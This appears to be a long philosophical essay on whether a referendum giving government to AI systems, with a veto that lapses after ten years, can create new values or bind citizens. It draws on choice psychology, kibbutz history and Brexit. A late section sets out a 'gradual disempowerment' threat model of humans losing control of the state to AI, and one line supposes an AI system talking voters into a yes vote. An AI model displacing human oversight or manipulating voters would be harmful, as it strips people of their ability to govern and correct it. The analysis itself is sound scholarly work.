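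This describes the music student well, but only because there is something in the music to learn. A recruit to a cult also acts on an incomplete understanding, relies on teachers and expects to understand more later, and he may feel just as strongly that he is making progress. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether what each is learning to value is worth valuing, and neither can establish that by feeling that it is.

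Aspiring would also be harder for the voters than for the music student. She has a teacher who already loves the music, she can practise, and she can drop the class. The voters have no such teacher, because nobody has lived this way yet. They could practise during the first ten years by accepting rulings that they could veto. Anyone who found nothing to value in this could argue for using the veto more. But after ten years the voters lose the option of stopping, just when they have learned most about the life they are trying to value.

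Gradual change would be easier to explain on Simone de Beauvoir's view of people's projects than on Sartre's. Webber (2023), in *Rethinking Existentialism*, explains that for Sartre a project lasts only while the person keeps endorsing it. Beauvoir thought that projects settle, like sediment, as people go on endorsing them. If she was right, ten years of practice could leave the voters with a value that is hard to dislodge, much as Pettit thinks years of public declarations can. But that value would come from the ten years of practice, not from the vote itself.

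### Does choosing make people like what they chose?

Psychologists have been testing whether choices cause preferences since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of items, such as albums or posters. They choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Usually the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers measure the effect as follows:

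spread = (change in rating of chosen item) − (change in rating of rejected item)

The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do doesn't fit what they like. Someone who has turned down a good album can reduce the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good after all.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the experiment could give this result even if choosing had no effect on anyone. Suppose a woman's true liking for two albums is 6.8 and 7.3. Her ratings are rough, and she gives both a 7. Asked to choose, she will probably take the one she really likes more. When she rates them again, the ratings will on average be close to her true liking:

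spread = (7.3 − 7) − (6.8 − 7) = 0.5

Her tastes haven't changed. Her choice has simply revealed a preference that the first ratings missed.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times, holding every participant's true preferences fixed. The chosen items still ended up with higher ratings than the rejected ones. The effect was also larger after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern researchers had long taken as a sign of dissonance. Izuma and Murayama concluded that psychologists should stop using the original design and retest the older findings.

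One solution is to have people choose without knowing what they are choosing. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan asked participants to rate holiday destinations before and after a blind choice. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, the participants thought they were responding to options shown too briefly to see, but the options were dummies. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Their ratings didn't rise when they believed a computer had made the choice.

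Other researchers have since developed more designs that avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results in a meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, and concluded that choosing changes what people like. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports no sign of the effect in a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk.

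It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews some early experiments with conflicting results. In one, people's new ratings of books held steady for half an hour. In another, people briefly regretted their choices, and after 90 minutes their ratings of jobs were back where they started. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a later experiment in which people still preferred the holiday destinations they had chosen three years earlier, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than followed a computer's instructions. That comparison alone doesn't answer Chen and Risen, because only a person's own choice reveals what she already preferred.

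People seem to work out their preferences partly from what they think they chose. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an earlier experiment in which participants tasted jams and picked their favourite. The experimenters secretly switched the jams, and participants then defended a choice they had not made.

This research gives the supporters some limited evidence that deciding can cause liking. The experiments deal mostly with small shifts in preference between things that people already liked about equally. The blind-choice results also suggest that liking depends on people believing they made the choice themselves. If the referendum passes by 51 votes to 49, the 49 who voted no won't believe that, and the 51 who voted yes may not either, since each cast only one vote in 100. Shahar Hechtlinger, a psychologist who studies life-changing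 decisions, cautions in Unraveling Behavior's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions* that most of what researchers know about how people decide comes from smaller choices, such as gambles for money.

### Major decisions by coin toss

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2016) studied bigger decisions through a website where undecided people let a virtual coin advise them. They asked whether to quit a job, leave a partner or have a child, but also whether to dye their hair. He collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year and surveyed people two and six months later. Some participants also named a friend or relative who could confirm their answers.

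Nobody had to obey the coin. On decisions that Levitt classed as important, people whom it told to make a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to report having made one. He couldn't simply compare the happiness of people who changed with that of people who didn't, because the two groups differed in other ways, such as age and income. But chance alone determined who got heads, so he could compare everyone who was told to change with everyone who was told not to:

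effect of changing = (difference in average happiness) ÷ (difference in share who changed)

For important decisions, the estimate after six months was 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is the difference of about 0.24 points between the two groups divided by 0.112. The estimate after two months was 0.55, but this was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Less important decisions had no clear effect at either time. In the version he published in 2021, Levitt adds that people told to make an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

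The method assumes that the coin affected happiness only by leading people to change. If getting heads raised average happiness by 0.05 points in some other way, for example because people enjoyed being given permission to change, the estimate would be about 0.45 points too high. The participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, male, highly educated and already interested in Levitt's work, and they were willing to consult a coin about decisions as serious as whether to end a marriage. Many didn't answer the later survey, but Levitt used the friends' reports to check for the kind of selective response that would most distort his estimate and found no evidence of it.

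Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show that deciding makes people value what they chose. The people who stayed in their jobs also made a decision. If deciding made everyone like the outcome a little more, both groups would benefit, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Levitt himself interprets the result to mean that people are too cautious about major changes.

His result does bear on whether the reasons in a hard choice have run out. The participants all found their decisions difficult, and some probably thought neither option was better. Yet those who made a change ended up happier on average. Happiness isn't all that matters in choosing a job or a partner, but this suggests that many people who feel torn don't know which option is better for them, and that their options are not on a par.

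The experiment provides the least evidence about the decisions that philosophers discuss most. Only 181 people who were deciding whether to have a child answered the six-month survey, and a child conceived after the coin toss would usually not have been born by then.

### Liking what can't be changed

People can't reverse the referendum's result after ten years, and this may also affect what they like. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert studied this effect in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002). Photography students made prints of two of their own pictures and had to give one away. Some had a few days to exchange the print they kept for the other one, while the rest had to make a final choice. Later, the students who couldn't exchange their print liked it more than those who could.

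Students wrongly predicted that being able to change their minds would not affect how much they liked the picture, and when Gilbert and Ebert offered a choice, most preferred to keep the option open. A plausible explanation is that people who are stuck with something start looking for what is good about it, while people who can still exchange it keep thinking about what is wrong with it.

The supporters could use this finding to defend letting the veto lapse, arguing that people want to keep it because they don't realise how much more contented they would be without it. That may be true, but the veto exists to let people correct mistakes. If people would be happier without it whether or not the systems were making mistakes, their happiness would be no argument for giving it up.

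The finding should also make us cautious about approval that comes after the veto lapses, since it shows that people can like the same thing more just because they can't exchange it. But a photograph is a very small thing compared with a form of government, and the students chose their own prints, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to something others have imposed on them. It also doesn't show whether whole communities react in the same way.

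### Gauguin and the judgement of success

Some philosophers think the outcome of a decision can justify it. In *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. When he leaves, he can't know whether he will become a great artist. Williams argues that only success could justify his choice.

He distinguishes two ways the painter could fail. If he is injured on the voyage and can never paint again, his project hasn't been properly tested, and nothing has shown that he was wrong to attempt it. If he reaches Tahiti and turns out to be a mediocre painter, the project itself has failed, and he was wrong. The referendum could go badly in the same two ways. An earthquake might destroy the data centres before anyone learns what life under AI administration is like. Or the systems might work perfectly while people find that,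 without any part in public life, they have lost something they can't replace.

Sartre also compares moral choice to painting, and says that nobody can judge a picture until the artist has made it. But Williams thinks that if a painter left his wife and children and made a great picture, they could still say that he had wronged them. Williams also notices that the later self who judges the choice is partly a product of it. A successful painter cares about painting in a way he might not if he had stayed at home.

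Chang's theory would give a different verdict, because on her view whether the painter was right to leave depends on the reasons he had at the time. If his given reasons favoured staying with his family, painting a masterpiece later could not change that. He could conclude from his success only that he was lucky, or perhaps that he had judged his own talent well.

On either view, the painter has an advantage over the voters, because people who never left their families for Tahiti can judge whether his pictures are any good. After twenty years of AI administration, everyone in the country will have lived with the decision they are asked to judge. Foreigners could still give an independent opinion of its hospitals and courts, but would find it harder to say what living there is like.

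### "I'll be glad I did it"

Supporters might offer voters a simpler argument: if you vote yes, you will be glad you did, so you should vote yes. Elizabeth Harman examined this form of reasoning in a 2009 paper. Such reasoning often works well. For example, a writer tempted to go to the cinema may realise that she will be glad tomorrow if she stays in and works, and conclude that she should.

But suppose parents could have their baby's deafness cured. If they decide not to, the child will grow up with a character, friends and achievements closely connected with being deaf. The parents will love the person he has become and be glad they didn't change him. It doesn't follow that they should refuse the cure, because if they accept it, they will love the person he becomes then and be glad they accepted it.

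Harman explains that people can reasonably become attached to what actually exists and therefore prefer the past that led to it, even if a different choice would have been better. The father who became as boring as his friends may be happy with his choice for this reason. The writer's case is different because she would be glad tomorrow about something she already cares about tonight, which is finishing her work.

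The same thing would happen after a yes vote. Suppose a planning official loses her job to the AI systems, retrains as a nurse and meets her husband at the hospital. Twenty years later they have a daughter, who would not exist if the country had voted no. The mother is glad that it voted yes, and it is reasonable for her to be. But we can't infer from her gladness whether AI administration was a good idea, because if the country had voted no, she might well have met someone else and been just as glad about that vote.

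If future gladness can't justify such a decision, perhaps people's present values can. *Choosing to be changed* gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She doesn't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need. This gives her good reason to go, however she feels about it afterwards. Duncan (2020), in *Commitment and transformative choice*, similarly argues that people's existing commitments can give them the grounds they need.

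The supporters can't argue this way for the life they promise, because they concede that people don't value it yet. They could appeal to things people already value, such as honest officials and equal treatment. That would be a respectable argument, but it would rely on given reasons, and anyone who values self-government could reply with given reasons of their own.

### Approval after twenty years

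Suppose the country votes yes. Twenty years later, ten years after the veto lapsed, a survey finds that 80% of people approve of AI administration. The supporters say this proves them right.

How much the survey shows depends on how likely people would have been to approve of a bad system. Suppose that before the survey we thought there was a 50% chance that the system was good for people, and that a good system would win this much approval 90% of the time. If people could still get rid of the system, a bad one might win it only 30% of the time. The survey would then raise our estimate considerably:

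chance that the system is good = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

But suppose that people tend to make their peace with whatever they can't change, so that a bad system would win the same approval 80% of the time:

chance that the system is good = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The approval is the same, but it has barely moved our estimate. When people are inclined to approve of anything irreversible, their disapproval is better evidence than their approval. If the survey had not found this approval, our estimate would have fallen from 50% to about 33%.

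These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong the tendency would be. One way to learn more than a single survey can show is to compare approval shortly before the veto lapses with approval shortly afterwards. If it jumps from 60 to 80 while hospitals, courts and benefits stay the same, some people have probably started to approve because they no longer have a choice. If it was already 80 in the ninth year, the result is more impressive, because people approved of the systems' decisions while they could still block them.

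It would also help to know why people approve. If someone says that her appeal took two days instead of a year, others can check that, but someone who says that she can't imagine living any other way may only be used to the system. A comparison with a similar country that voted no would be useful too. If 80 out of 100 people there approve of governing themselves, the two surveys together suggest that people mostly approve of whatever system they have.

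The survey may also leave out the people who minded most. Some opponents will have emigrated, and those who stayed may be less willing to answer. Levitt found that, among people who had made important changes, the happy ones were especially likely to respond to his survey.

Approval that survived all these checks would be good evidence that people were living well by standards they could explain to an outsider. It would not show that the voters had committed to anything twenty years earlier, or that their given reasons had run out when they voted, because a reckless decision can also turn out well. It also would not show that the vote had caused the approval, since twenty years of living under the system might have been enough to produce it.

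Even if people approved only out of habit, their approval would matter to what should happen next. After twenty years, they would have built careers and families around the arrangement, and they would lose a great deal if it were dismantled. That is a given reason to keep AI administration, and it could be a strong one even if the country should never have adopted it. But the citizens could no longer decide whether to keep it, because they gave up their veto ten years before the survey.

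## Ask whether a society can decide as one agent

Suppose all 100 voters in the referendum case have thought hard about the choice. Forty conclude that self-government is better and vote no. Thirty conclude that AI administration is better and vote yes. The other thirty find the two options on a par, put their will behind a public life without favours, and vote yes too. AI administration wins 60 to 40.

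The supporters announce that the country's reasons had run out and that the country has now committed. But reasons had run out for only thirty of the hundred voters. The other seventy thought one option was better and voted for it, so they had nothing left to settle by committing. If the country has committed, it can't be because most of its citizens did. The supporters need to explain how a group can judge that its reasons have run out, or commit, when most of its members have done neither.

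### Committing together

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains what groups do by what their members owe one another. In *Joint Commitment*, she argues that joint commitment is at the core of our everyday ideas of making an agreement and acting together, and suggests that it also underlies collective belief and collective valuing. People form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit them all in a certain way, and everyone knows that the others have done so. Each then owes it to the rest to do his or her part. If two friends agree to walk to the top of a hill and one turns back without a word, the other is entitled to complain. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) adds that each needs the other's concurrence to leave early.

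This makes a joint commitment harder to escape than a personal one. It also clarifies the difference between breaking a commitment and ending it, a distinction Schaab found missing from Chang's account. A joint commitment ends when everyone agrees to end it, and a member who stops before then has broken it. *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* describes how unexpected events can also dissolve one, as might happen if the friends found that a landslide had carried away the path.

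Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that a group can also intend something that none of its members personally intends. Each of the two friends may have privately decided to stop halfway, but until they talk about it, their plan is still to reach the top. If valuing works the same way, a country could value life under AI administration while many of its citizens privately dislike it. They would owe it to one another to speak and act as members of a country that values such a life. The supporters promised more, since they said that people would actually come to value that life.

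It is also doubtful that the referendum forms this kind of joint commitment. Gilbert says that large groups pose no problem for her account, but everyone in the group must have shown readiness, at least tacitly. By voting, all 100 people arguably show that they are ready to go by the count. That would commit them jointly to accepting the result, but not to valuing it. If a family votes on where to spend its holiday, the daughter who wanted the mountains may have agreed to go to the seaside, but she hasn't agreed to love the sea. (Whether the forty who lost are really bound by having taken part is a question about their rights, which needs its own treatment.)

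### Judging as a group

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit start from judgements instead of obligations. They hold that a group is an agent if it forms judgements and aims of its own and acts on them consistently. A group can't do this reliably just by following the majority on every question.

In a hypothetical case, a commission of three people must decide whether to recommend AI administration. Its members agree to recommend it if and only if the systems are reliable and people could correct the systems' mistakes.

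| Member | Are the systems reliable? | Could people correct their mistakes? | Recommend AI administration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three accept. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described this problem in courts with several judges. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements on linked questions like these can guarantee complete and consistent results if it allows members to hold any consistent set of judgements, gives every member the same influence, and treats every question the same way.

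A group therefore has to give something up. The commission could give up voting on the recommendation and infer it from votes on the two conditions. It would then recommend AI administration, although two of its three members are against recommending it. List and Pettit regard a group that reasons this way as an agent whose judgements need not match those of most of its members.

Critics reply that this makes a group look more like a mind than it is. Ben opposes the recommendation, and he can block it by pretending to think the systems are unreliable. The commission then finds them unreliable by two votes to one. An observer who treated the commission as a single thinker would look for evidence that had changed its view, but the view changed only because Ben voted tactically.

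### Sixty votes to forty

The voters may have been answering different questions. If each asked which option would be better for her own life, all three groups could be right, since a planning official who would lose her job and a patient waiting for an operation have different things at stake. But then we could not infer anything about the country's reasons from the fact that thirty people's reasons had run out.

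If the voters asked which option would be better for the country, at most one group is right. If the options are on a par, the country's given reasons have run out even though seventy voters believe otherwise. If self-government is better, those reasons haven't run out, even though thirty voters sincerely believe they have. So the country's reasons can be on a par when most members judge that they aren't, but counting votes can't show whether they are. It can only show what the country judges, and even that is difficult.

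Suppose officials ask the same 100 people about every way the two options might compare:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government is better | 40 | 60 |
| AI administration is better | 30 | 70 |
| They are equally good | 0 | 100 |
| They are on a par | 30 | 70 |

A majority rejects each statement. Taken literally, these answers imply that the options can't be compared at all, which nobody in the country believes. List and Pettit's solution is to infer one answer from the others, but the country's conclusion then depends on which question it leaves until last. If it leaves parity until last, it concludes that the options are on a par. If it leaves AI administration until last, it concludes that AI administration is better, although 70 of the 100 people disagree. It could even conclude that the options are equally good, which all 100 reject.

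There is some reason to leave parity until last, since a country that infers parity from the failure of the other three relations is following Chang's own method. The supporters' best argument is that, by this procedure, the country itself judges its reasons to be on a par, even though only 30 citizens do. But the procedure would give the same result if 49 citizens were certain that self-government was better, 49 were certain that it was worse, and two found the options on a par. A bitterly divided country would then count as one whose reasons had run out, and a commitment could settle a question that 98 of its 100 citizens think the reasons already settle.

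Even if the country has judged that its reasons ran out, it hasn't committed. Thirty of the sixty yes voters judged that AI administration is better, which the country as a group has just rejected by 70 to 30. The other thirty committed to it. Their votes determined the result, because AI administration needed at least 21 of them to reach 51, and it would have lost by 55 to 45 if they had split evenly. But on Chang's theory, each of them created a reason only for herself, just as a woman who commits to the bond with her future child gives her neighbour no reason to have a child.

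A country that wanted to commit as a group could hold two votes. In the first, people would judge how the options compare. If they found neither better, they would vote again on whether to commit the country to one of them. Some people would have to take part in the second vote even though they reject the finding that neither option is better, but members of courts and committees routinely do this. The supporters' ballot has only one question, so nobody can tell from the result how many voters were judging the options and how many were committing to one.

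On Gilbert's account, none of this affects whether the citizens are bound. People who jointly commit to a foolish plan still owe it to one another to carry it out until they release one another. So the 100 voters might have to respect the result even if self-government was plainly better. That would give the supporters a good answer to someone who cheats or sabotages the count, but it wouldn't show that the vote created a reason to value the new life, which is what they claimed.

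### A people that must exist before it can decide

The supporters say that living under the new laws will make people value them, but the citizens have to approve the laws first. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described this circle in *The Social Contract* (1762). A new people needs public spirit to recognise good laws, but it gets that spirit from living under them.

Rousseau's solution is a lawgiver, an exceptional person who designs the institutions and is prepared to change human nature. The lawgiver can't force people to accept the laws, because then they wouldn't be free, and he can't convince them with arguments, because they don't yet understand the reasons. So he claims that the laws come from the gods. This gets the laws adopted, but it doesn't show that people judged soundly in adopting them. Rousseau insisted that the lawgiver hold no power over the citizens, so that he couldn't use the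 laws for his own ends. The referendum proposal lacks this safeguard, because the systems that draft the law also govern by it.

Jacques Derrida found another circle in a 1976 lecture on the American Declaration of Independence. The representatives signed in the name of the people of the colonies, but a free and independent people with the right to authorise their signature didn't exist until the representatives had signed. Derrida thought nobody could decide whether the document reports that the people are independent or makes them so. In his account, the signature creates the signer, who then appears to have had the right to sign all along.

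The same difficulty arises for group agents in general. A group becomes an agent by adopting a way of reaching consistent judgements, but it seems that only an agent could adopt one. In practice, groups probably become agents gradually, as members go along with a procedure and other people begin to hold the group to what it says.

Unlike Derrida's colonists, the country in the referendum case already has an electoral roll and a law on referendums, so it is clear who is voting. But it does not yet have a people that values life under AI administration. When the supporters declare on the night of the vote that "we are now a people who value this", they present as fact something that could only become true later, if at all.

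Jed Rubenfeld, an American constitutional lawyer, thinks that a people governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over time, much as a person gives her life a direction by carrying out what she set out to do. His view is a reason to look beyond a single vote when asking whether a society can decide as one agent. *Answering the Dispersed Self and Nation* (2015), a published response to his book *Freedom and Time*, explains that he wanted to know why nine Supreme Court justices may overturn the choices of a democratic majority. It seems that they can't if self-government means following the people's present will. But on Rubenfeld's view, a constitution records a people's commitments, and judges can help a nation keep them when today's majority would rather not.

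If he is right, the circle is less of a problem, because a people doesn't have to be complete before it acts. It can begin something and become its author by keeping to it for generations. The supporters could say the same about their referendum and ask everyone to judge it by what the country does over the following decades.

This defence works only while the country can break its commitment. During the ten years of the veto, people who leave an unwelcome ruling in place because they value a public life without favours are living up to their commitment. After that, the ruling stands whatever they do. A man who promises to stop drinking keeps his promise when he walks past a bar every evening, but if someone locks him in a room without alcohol, he is sober without having to keep it. Rubenfeld's account therefore gives more support to a referendum that keeps the veto than to the one on the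 ballot. It also doesn't explain why people should have to keep a commitment made before they were born.

### The kibbutz

The founders of the kibbutzim, communal settlements that began in 1910 in what is now Israel, tried to remake themselves together. Abramitzky (2011), in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*, writes that they wanted to create a "new human being" who would care more about the group than about himself. They shared income equally, owned everything in common and did without cash. Their children lived together in houses of their own, where they learned to help the weak and to value cooperation over competition.

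Conditions were much better for collective self-making than they would be after a referendum. The founders were young, had often trained together for a long time, and had each decided to join. Anyone who disliked the life could leave. In Gilbert's terms, they had all openly shown they were ready to commit. The experiment also lasted. Membership rose from about 69,000 in 1952 to almost 125,000 in 1990, and for many years members lived better than the average Israeli.

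It is harder to say how far they became new people. Equal sharing was also good insurance when malaria could keep half the workforce in bed, so people who cared mainly about their own families had a reason to support it. Members also responded to incentives as other people do. Abramitzky followed 1,577 working-age people living in a kibbutz in 1983. By 1995, 343 of them, or about 22%, had left, and those with more education and skills were more likely to go. This rate was still lower than in other rural areas, probably because leaving was so expensive. Members had no savings or house of their own, and for many years the kibbutzim discouraged higher education, which would have helped members find work elsewhere.

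Values affected whether kibbutzim kept equal sharing. When they came under financial pressure from the late 1980s, those in the more socialist of the two main movements were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep it. *The Limits of Equality*, another study of these communities, also finds that ideology contributed to equality, as did wealth, which made staying more attractive. But by 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. Each generation had been less ideological than the one before. Abramitzky thinks this was largely because later members were born into the kibbutz and had never actively chosen it.

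Diao (2020) offers a different explanation in *Collective Defense by Common Property Arrangements*. Equal sharing helped the settlements defend themselves, so they needed it less once outside threats declined. If this is the main explanation, the founders' values depended more on their circumstances than they realised. On either explanation, the children didn't simply inherit their parents' commitments. The kibbutzim could give up equal sharing when it no longer suited them, whereas the grandchildren of the referendum's voters could not give up AI administration.

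The retreat from equal sharing was itself a collective decision, and researchers have better evidence about its effects than about those of the founding. To introduce wages based on the market, a kibbutz needed 75% of the votes at a meeting that at least two-thirds of the members attended. The smallest share of all members that could pass the reform was therefore:

0.75 × 2/3 = 50%

With everyone voting, the referendum's 60 votes out of 100 would have fallen well short of this rule.

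*The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) compared 61 kibbutzim that adopted the reform a year before a national election with 59 that adopted it a year after one, and found that the reform moved votes from the left towards the centre and right. About 14,600 survey responses from 1993 to 2011 showed that, after the reform, members became more favourable to unequal pay and less favourable to common ownership of the means of production. They also became more supportive of a safety net for weak members, and their belief in the principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" didn't change.

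A community can vote for new institutions and then come to value them more, but here the vote itself may have contributed little to that change. Attitudes began to shift about two years before the reform passed, when members usually started debating it, and shifted further afterwards. The researchers attribute the effects mainly to better living standards and a better work ethic under the new system, which makes the change event-based in Chang's terms. The surveys were anonymous and reached different people each year, so they can't show which members changed their minds.

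### Brexit

In June 2016, 52% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. *Divided by the Vote* (Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, 2020) notes that in 2015 fewer than 10% of people named the EU as one of the two most important issues facing the country. But when YouGov asked people in September 2017 whether they thought of themselves as a Leaver, a Remainer or neither, 37% said Leaver and 38% said Remainer. Together they made up 75%, slightly more than the 74% who identified with any political party.

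These labels meant more than an opinion about trade or immigration. Hobolt and her colleagues found that each side considered itself honest and open-minded and the other side selfish and hypocritical. On average, only about a third of people said they would be happy for their child to marry someone from the other side. In one experiment, about 1,650 people chose between imaginary lodgers who differed in age, hobbies, work and politics, and both Leavers and Remainers preferred to live with someone from their own side. On a five-point scale, Leavers also rated the past year's economy almost three-quarters of a point higher than Remainers did, even after the researchers accounted for party loyalty.

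Ten years after the Brexit vote, two-thirds of people still felt like a Leaver or a Remainer, Hobolt said in an interview with the London School of Economics (LSE), *How Brexit remade Britain's political identities* (2026). She thinks such identities form only when an issue is both important and divisive, when people have to express a position on it, and when the existing parties don't absorb the disagreement. Voting matters because people who have taken a side find it harder to change their minds without admitting they were wrong.

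This is the best evidence for the supporters' claim that a referendum can change who people are. It is also a warning, because Britain split into two opposed groups of roughly equal size instead of becoming one people with a new value. Most referendums don't have this effect, but one on AI administration could meet all of Hobolt's conditions. The sixty and the forty might each come to see their vote as part of who they are, including the thirty people who had found neither option better. A voter who committed to AI administration when her reasons were balanced might insist five years later that it had always been obviously superior. Later judgements of the systems would also be less reliable if people who voted yes thought hospital queues had shortened while people who voted no thought the same queues had lengthened.

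The vote may not have created the British identities. When the British Election Study asked people in April 2016, two months before the referendum, most already said they felt closer to one side. The question encouraged them to pick a side, so their answers may exaggerate how attached they were. The identities also followed existing differences, especially in age and education. The campaign gave people names for these differences and a reason to care about them, and the vote may then have entrenched the identities that had begun to form.

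### A change that nobody decided

In both histories, people argued about a proposal and then voted on it. A society can also change without a debate or a vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to take power from them.

Their argument about the state begins with governments' dependence on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police who may refuse an order, and for officials who apply the law with some judgement. This dependence gives even undemocratic rulers a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI systems come to do most of the work, earn most of the taxable income and staff the security services, that reason weakens. Governments still have strong reasons to use these systems, because they are cheaper than officials and because countries that refuse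 may fall behind their rivals. Elections could continue, and politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

People might not notice that they are losing control, because crime could fall and public services could improve at the same time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and says no single agent or event causes it.

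Nobody has observed the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and from comparisons, such as countries that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments could also reverse some of the steps if they saw where they led. But the argument requires only ordinary decisions by ministers and companies, so it is a plausible account of how a society might drift.

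Suppose that a government makes 100 kinds of decision, and each year hands AI systems a tenth of those that people still make. In no year does it hand over more than ten. The number that AI systems make after *n* years is:

100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

That gives 52 after seven years and 88 after twenty. Parliament may have approved every transfer for good reasons, and most citizens may have agreed with each one, while a majority would have rejected the final arrangement if asked. Like the commission with inconsistent answers, the country would have reached a position that doesn't follow from any judgement it made about the whole. Its members would have drifted, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense.

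If the referendum takes place at the end of such a process, voters may only be ratifying what has already happened. The clearest sign would be that the country couldn't readily act on a no vote. If it has dismissed its planning officers and closed the courses that trained them, and would need fifteen years to replace them, self-government isn't really available even though it is on the ballot. Before the vote, an independent body could estimate how long a return to human administration would take and what it would cost. It could also test the estimate by having people run one service, such as housing benefit, for six months.

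It would help to check how much influence people had in the years before the vote. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation has become, what part AI plays in making policy, and whether elections still affect what governments do. If power passed from one party to its rival and the budget barely changed, voters had probably already lost much of their say. Ministers who accepted 998 of an AI adviser's last 1,000 recommendations may have had a good adviser. They are more likely to have stopped deciding for themselves if they can't explain why they rejected the other two or what would make them reject another.

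An early shift in opinion is harder to interpret. Kibbutz members changed their attitudes before they voted, but they did so while debating a reform they could still defeat, which is part of how a group makes up its mind. It would be different if people had grown used to AI rulings over ten years and first learned they had a choice when the ballot papers arrived. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking voters what they think would happen if the proposal were rejected. People who are deciding should be able to describe how life after a no vote would differ from life after a yes vote, even if they disagree about which is better.

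A vote on AI administration can ratify changes that have already happened and still decide others. By polling day, the country may depend so heavily on AI systems that a no vote would change little about how it handles taxes or planning in the next few years. But if people can still block what the systems do, a separate ballot question on ending that veto would give them a decision to make, even if they had drifted into everything else.

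## Ask whom the decision can bind

Suppose the country in the referendum case can decide as one agent, and AI administration wins by 60 votes to 40. The result will apply to the forty people who voted no, to children too young to vote, and to people born decades later. Some of the sixty may complain afterwards that they voted yes only because an AI system had talked them into it.

The government could make all these people live under AI administration, but that wouldn't mean they ought to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three things people may mean by legitimate authority: that a state may rightly use force to impose its rules, that citizens have a duty to obey those rules, or that they owe this duty to the state because it has a right to rule. Here, a decision binds people if it gives them a duty to go along with it even if they think it is mistaken.

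### Why a minority should accept the result

A majority of sixty needs more than its size to justify binding the other forty. Jeremy Waldron, a philosopher of law, remarks in *Waldron on Democracy* that nobody thinks "any old bunch of people is entitled to impose a decision on others" merely by being larger. He defends majority decision in *Law and Disagreement* by arguing that when people disagree about their rights, the respectful way to settle the matter is for those who hold the rights to decide it together. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes his view that giving each vote equal weight "is a way of respecting persons".

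Waldron also assumes, as the philosopher David Estlund explains, that political authority must in principle be justifiable to everyone it claims to bind, including many people who are mistaken. So the sixty can't justify the decision to the forty just by saying that the forty are wrong about AI administration. They can say that the country counted every vote equally, which the forty can accept without changing their minds.

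Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, gives a fuller account. His argument, filled in with his account of why people must obey, runs as follows:

1. Justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally.
2. People disagree about what this involves, and they tend to be biased towards their own interests.
3. They therefore need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals, even when they think its laws are mistaken. Christiano calls this public equality.
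4. An equal say in making disputed laws is a way of treating people as equals that everyone can see.
5. Someone who ignores a law made in this way claims a greater right than other people to decide how they should all live.

On this view, a citizen who stops paying a tax because she voted against it treats her neighbours as inferiors, even if she is right about the tax.

An older objection is that people who live under laws they voted against aren't governing themselves, so only a unanimous decision could bind everyone. But in a group of 100, requiring unanimity would let one person who liked the existing arrangement overrule the other 99, which is hard to describe as an equal say.

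Christiano's argument also limits what a majority can do. If a majority votes for an unjust war, its citizens have a reason to go along because it has treated them as equals, but the wrong done to the victims may outweigh that reason. If a majority knowingly takes away the core of people's democratic or liberal rights, Christiano thinks they no longer have a duty to obey, because that duty came from the public equality that the majority has violated.

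Corey Brettschneider disagrees and thinks a democratic decision always keeps some weight. In reply, Christiano imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. The citizen clearly has no duty to accept the ban. But if a whole electorate's decision had weight of its own, it is hard to see how one person's interest in casting one or two votes could outweigh it.

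Supporters of AI administration might answer that their proposal singles nobody out, because once the veto lapses all citizens will equally have no say. But on Christiano's argument people must have an equal say, not just equal amounts of power, because they will go on disagreeing about what justice requires. The forty would also have a complaint of their own, that the majority's judgement on one day would govern them for the rest of their lives, while theirs could never govern anybody.

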